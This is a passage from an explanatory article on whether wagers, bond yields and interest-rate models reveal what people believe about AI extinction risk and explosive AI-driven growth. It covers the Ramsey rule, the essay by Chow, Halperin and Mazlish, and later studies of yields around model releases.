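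A house solves the problem more neatly because, as the writer Gwern pointed out under Jones's post, a person who mortgages one has the borrowed money and still has somewhere to live. Colbourn offered to pledge a house he rents out in Manchester, but people told him that a court would probably not enforce the contract. In the deal with bruce, the repayment was worded as a conditional gift to try to get round this. bruce (2025) shared a template for others to use in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, but warned that it guaranteed nothing.

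In August 2026 a commenter on LessWrong suggested giving the pessimist a year to repay after the bet is settled, so that they could spend all their money beforehand and earn the repayment afterwards. For a salaried person who owes a few thousand dollars, this largely removes the need to set money aside. It helps little with a debt of $250,000, and the optimist would be lending to somebody with no savings. It also assumes that people can still find paid work in a world with much more capable AI.

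### Bets that survivors can settle

Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, thought these difficulties left both sides of a prepaid bet with muddled incentives. In August 2026 he proposed that pessimists bet instead on protective policies passing, such as an American moratorium on new data centres or a serious agreement between the United States and China on frontier AI. The pessimist would win money if the policy passes, when they expect to have longer to enjoy it, and lose money if it fails, when they expect to die sooner. The other bettor only has to think the policy is less likely to pass than the pessimist does, and need not be an AI optimist.

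This lets a pessimist accept odds that other people would refuse. Suppose a moratorium has a 10% chance of passing and a contract pays $1 if it does. If money is worth 50% more to the pessimist in futures with a moratorium than in futures without one, they should be willing to pay up to about 14 cents for the contract, while anyone else would pay at most 10.

However, money might be worth less in those futures. One commenter replied that money spent on reducing the risk is most useful when policy is middling, since it is unnecessary if policy is excellent and futile if policy is hopeless. Another observed that a well-aligned superintelligence could make nearly everything cheap. If a dollar is worth only half as much after a moratorium, the same pessimist should pay no more than about 5 cents, and would do better to bet against the policy they want. Lermen answered that he meant the ordinary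 value of having money to spend, which favours his version. Still, an outsider who sees someone buy the contract at 12 cents learns little about their fear of AI, since the buyer may just be more hopeful about Congress.

Economic growth is easier to bet on, and that same month five people did so for much higher stakes. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen together risked $60,000. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho risked $240,000 against them, most of it Ho's. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real American GDP per person is at least 15% above its peak as of a year earlier. Using the earlier peak means a rebound from a recession does not count. Only humans count as persons, even if official statistics one day include AIs.

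Nobody pays until the result is known, and there is no escrow, so interest rates do not distort the odds as they do in a prepaid bet. MacAskill's side risks $60,000 to win $240,000, so it breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. This assumes a dollar is worth the same in a boom. If it were worth half as much because everyone was so much richer, the break-even chance would be 33%. Caplan tried to allow for this in an earlier bet, described in *Explosive Growth Bet*. He staked $2,000 worth of the S&P 500 at its July 2023 price against $500 worth from Matthew Barnett, who thinks world output could grow 30% in a year by 2043. Caplan reasoned that $2,000 in cash would be trivial if Barnett was right. The 2026 bet adjusts the stakes only for inflation, though MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks.

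Alex Tabarrok, Cowen's co-blogger at Marginal Revolution, likes to call a bet "a tax on bullshit". In *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he wrote that neither party to this bet was bullshitting, but that he would side with Moll.

The bet tests whether AI will soon transform the American economy, not whether it will kill everyone. An enthusiast who sees no danger could take MacAskill's side, and so could a pessimist who expects a boom, as Tom Chivers does. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone before it does much for GDP has no reason to take either side, because nobody pays if everyone dies before a qualifying quarter. If 2033 ends without a boom, that would count against pessimists who expected very powerful AI to transform the economy by then, but less against those who expect AI to develop slowly and turn on people later.

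## What interest rates say about AI

Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky was a loan between two people. Governments also borrow, often for decades, from anyone willing to lend, and the rate they pay is public. If lenders thought the world might end before repayment, they would prefer to spend their money, and governments would have to offer higher interest rates. At the start of 2023, long-term real interest rates were low. *AGI and the EMH*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, bases its argument on that fact, and later research on AI and bond prices starts from that argument.

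### Why doom and boom both raise rates

The essay relies on the Ramsey rule, a textbook formula for the real interest rate. With the risk of extinction as a separate term, the formula is

*r* = *ρ* + *h* + *γg*

- *r* is the real interest rate.
- *ρ* is impatience, the return people want for waiting a year even if nothing else changes.
- *h* is the chance of extinction in a given year. (The essay counts it as part of *ρ*.)
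- *γ* is how strongly people dislike uneven consumption, such as being poor one year and rich the next.
- *g* is the growth rate of consumption.

Suppose impatience is 1%, *γ* is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction. The interest rate is then 3%, so a lender wants $103 next year for $100 today. An extinction risk of 5% a year raises the rate to 8%. The lender now has a one-in-twenty chance of dying before they can spend the repayment, and wants about $108 to make up for that risk.

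Growth raises the interest rate because it makes a future dollar worth less. Someone who expects to be rich next year has little reason to save now, and will lend only at a high rate. The essay uses 30% annual growth to represent an economy transformed by AI. At that pace the formula gives a rate of 31%, while real rates in the essay's data had never passed 5%.

A pessimist and an enthusiast who both expect powerful AI soon should therefore expect bond prices to move in the same direction. Share prices are harder to interpret, since a boom might raise them and extinction would make them worthless.

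### What the essay found

The American 30-year real interest rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, after averaging 0.7% over the year. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%. A buyer who holds that bond to maturity will get back about 30% of the purchasing power they put in.

Chow and colleagues used the forecasts of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for a long study of when transformative AI might arrive, to estimate what interest rates should have been. In their model, transformative AI has a 2% chance of arriving each year at first, rising to 4% after 2036. If it arrives, there is a 15% chance that everyone dies and an 85% chance that economic growth jumps to 30%. The model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8% without transformative AI and 5.9% with Cotra's timelines.

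| Chance of transformative AI | Effect on the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | +0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | +1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | about +3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | +6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | +13 points |

The bottom two rows are strong evidence that investors did not expect transformative AI within ten years. The top two rows are much less informative. Even with no AI, the model gives a rate 1.2 percentage points above the actual one. The essay attributes this to things the model leaves out, such as saving for emergencies, and relies only on the differences between scenarios. That is reasonable, but the error is larger than the whole effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043, so low rates were close to no evidence against a belief of that size.

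The model also gives nearly the same interest rate whether AI makes people rich or kills them. The rate is 5.8% if AI is certain to be harmless when it comes, and 6.3% if it is certain to kill everyone. The rates are close because both prospects give people little reason to save today. After ten years of 30% growth, people would be nearly 14 times richer, so an extra dollar would be worth about a fourteenth of what it is worth to them now, and if they were dead it would be worth nothing to them.

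All this assumes that rates follow expected growth. In the essay's data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates came before faster growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, added surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. When forecasters raised their growth expectations by one point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. If that held at extremes, 30% growth would add about 14 points, which is still far outside anything on record. But many other things also move interest rates, and expected growth explained only about a quarter of the variation in rates on inflation-linked bonds and about 1% in a larger sample built from ordinary bonds.

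The evidence on extinction is indirect. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people who expect to die sooner invest less in the future. They don't show that bond prices reflect a danger to everyone at once. During the Cuban missile crisis, shares in companies with headquarters more exposed to the missiles fell further than others, but investors elsewhere would have survived a strike on one city and could have profited from their trades.

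### Two readings and two trades

Chow and colleagues gave two possible explanations for low rates: transformative AI is far off, or investors are mistaken. They leaned towards the first, reasoning that professionals rarely leave hundreds of billions of dollars unclaimed. They suggested two trades for anyone who believed the second.

One trade is to bet that real rates will rise, by shorting long-term government bonds. For each percentage point that rates rise, a bond's price falls by a percentage roughly equal to its duration, a measure of how long its payments take to arrive. A fund of long inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20 years would lose about 60% if rates rose by three points, and a short seller would gain that much. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had written publicly about holding a short position in 30-year government bonds.

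The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the return was mediocre, about 10% under favourable assumptions. That figure is about right for the average government bond, which the essay expected to fall by 12%, but too low for the long-dated fund. His broader complaint has held up better. He said believers in transformative AI had more profitable trades available, such as owning the companies that would gain from it. The 30-year real rate had risen to 2.75% by 31 March 2026, as Halperin noted in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). By the essay's rule of thumb, the short seller made about 23% before costs in more than three years, far less than Nvidia's shareholders made.

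The other trade is to borrow. Someone who expects a 50% chance of extinction next year, and the same income as now if it doesn't happen, should be willing to borrow at any real rate below 100%. The essay suggested that pessimists borrow now and give the money to AI safety work.

Halperin thought borrowing also answered Yudkowsky's argument that a trader who foresees doom never collects. An investor who alone knows that Google will pay an enormous dividend in 2030 can buy its shares. The investor profits early if others notice and the share price rises, and otherwise still collects the dividend. Halperin argued that someone who shorts bonds because the world will end in 2030 is in the same position. The short seller profits early if other investors catch on and rates rise, and otherwise has had a cheap loan that never falls due.

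This is right for anyone who gets to spend the borrowed money. Most small short sellers cannot spend it, because the broker keeps the proceeds of the sale as security. Funds that bet against bonds do not solve this problem, since buyers have to pay for them up front. If the world ends without warning, these traders will have gained nothing, so Yudkowsky's objection still applies to them.

An ordinary loan does give the borrower cash, but readers of the essay pointed out that nobody will lend an individual a large unsecured sum for fifteen years or more. Most people who wanted such a loan would default. Mortgages are the main exception. In 2021 Mowshowitz got a 30-year fixed-rate mortgage at 2.5%, and he later wrote that it had made him more than all his other income since. AI was only a small part of his reason, because he thought the rate was absurdly low anyway. A pessimist who owns a house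 can borrow the same way, but at a higher rate.

Even if every pessimist borrowed, interest rates would barely change. A hundred thousand people borrowing $100,000 each would raise $10 billion. That is less than a tenth of 1% of the American government debt held by private investors when the essay appeared, which was about $17 trillion. Low rates therefore can't show that pessimists are failing to act on their beliefs.

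### Do bond traders have a view on AI?

Mowshowitz mainly objected that low rates did not reflect any judgement about AI. He quoted a forum comment arguing that prices only combine what traders are thinking, and that anyone who searched a trading firm's internal messages for the effect of AI timelines on interest rates would find nothing. Mowshowitz thought this slightly too strong, because a few traders, himself included, had adjusted their holdings. But bets on AI were a tiny part of the money in bonds.

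A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay by Halperin and colleagues replied that denying that traders have thought about AI means rejecting the efficient market hypothesis. That seems correct, but it doesn't justify the inference from interest rates. Markets can efficiently price next quarter's inflation, which thousands of people are paid to forecast, and still misprice something that almost nobody at a bank has a reason to study.

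The big holders of long bonds also have little freedom to act. Pension funds need income to match the pensions they owe, and regulations push banks towards government debt. A pension manager who stopped providing for pensions after 2045, believing the world would probably have ended by then, would be in serious trouble. A trader convinced of doom might well quit and live off savings, and their opinion would then no longer affect prices.

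It is harder to claim in 2026 that bond investors ignore AI. The bond manager PIMCO has published a paper called *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* In February a widely read essay by Citrini described a scenario in which AI destroys white-collar incomes by 2028, and share prices apparently fell in response. But these investors are thinking about jobs, growth and profits, and there is no sign that many of them have formed a view on extinction.

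### Could AI lower interest rates?

Since 2025 several economists have proposed another explanation for low rates, which is that AI might not raise them in the first place.

In a January 2025 post on Marginal Revolution, Nicholas Decker argued that growth consists partly of improvements in goods such as televisions. If AI leads to things that no amount of money can buy today, such as a treatment for ageing, a dollar in 2040 could be worth more than a dollar now. People would then save more, and interest rates would fall. According to the 2023 working paper, new goods could indeed cancel the effect of a boom on rates, but a risk of extinction would still raise them.

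The economist Caleb Maresca has reached opposite results with different models. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households expect that when the technology arrives, they will receive the earnings of AI labour in proportion to their wealth. They race to own capital beforehand, even at a poor return, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the race. In his paper from the following year, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe rate falls to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets, and those who don't share in the gains may want safe savings more. Because models of the same technology can produce such different rates, a low rate is weak evidence about whether investors expect it.

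The latest version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term government bond yields fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began two or three weeks before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access.

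To check whether this was luck, they placed imaginary release dates at random in the same years, 5,000 times. After they adjusted for the number of different bonds tested, random dates produced movements this large about 4% of the time over three weeks either side of a release, and 13% of the time over six weeks. They also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the site Metaculus expected general AI sooner afterwards. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where forecasters did, whereas the Ramsey rule predicts a rise. There was no clear fall around the other 13.

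Taken literally, a simple version of the rule would mean that the 30 releases together cut expected growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, or cut the yearly chance investors assign to an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless abundance, by 2.9 points. The second reading requires investors to have put that chance at 2.9% or more a year when ChatGPT came out, which is very hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi also find the figures surprisingly large and consider other explanations, including Maresca's. Another is that AI profits go to wealthy people who save most of their gains. A third is that faster growth would make American government debt safer, though the price of insurance against a default showed no clear pattern around the releases.

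The falls in yields may also have been temporary. If each release had permanently lowered yields by a tenth of a percentage point, 30 releases would have lowered them by three points. Instead, the 30-year real rate rose by more than a point between the end of 2022 and March 2026, so either the effect faded or much larger forces pushed yields up.

Other forces certainly helped raise rates. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin said that the rate of 2.75% was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but still within historical norms and far below what explosive growth would produce. He attributed the rise since the pandemic mainly to central banks fighting inflation. He also thought AI companies were probably already raising rates by borrowing to build data centres, and mentioned a Meta bond of about $27 billion. According to *Progress and peril*, a report from the Bank for International Settlements,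 AI spending helped American growth exceed expectations. Large government deficits also push rates up, since a government that sells more bonds usually has to offer buyers a better return. The rise of just over one percentage point is almost exactly what the 2023 model predicts if investors went from ignoring AI to giving it a 20% chance within twenty years. But deficits, inflation policy and a construction boom could have produced the same rise without anyone changing their mind about AI.

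### Are prices a referendum on doom?

Cowen's claim that market prices are a referendum on the pessimists' predictions works only against extreme views. If every investor believed there was a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, the formula would add about 7 percentage points to the ten-year real rate, which would be obvious. If they all believed there was a 20% chance spread over thirty years, it would add only 0.7 points to the 30-year rate. If the investors who believed this owned only a tenth of the money in bonds, the effect would be about 0.07 points, which is less than yields often move in a day.

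Share prices, which Cowen mostly has in mind, are a worse guide than interest rates. An investor who fears a recession can sell shares and buy bonds, which pushes share prices down and bond prices up. Extinction would destroy the value of both, so an investor who fears it has no reason to swap one for the other and can act on that fear only by saving less and spending more.

The warning signs that Cowen expects also make the bond market harder to interpret, because people who fear trouble they might survive tend to save more and buy safe government debt. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that disasters of this kind are thought to lower real rates. Investors who expected Cowen's version of doom might therefore push yields down because of the turmoil and up because of the doom that follows, and the net effect could be close to zero. A pessimist who had shorted bonds could also lose money in the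 same panic in which Cowen's puts paid off.

Low yields are at least as strong evidence against explosive growth from AI as they are against AI doom. Halperin said that people in San Francisco are moving tens of billions of dollars, and their own careers, on the belief that another industrial revolution is close. Bond prices give that belief very little support, but they don't show that either the optimists or the pessimists are insincere.
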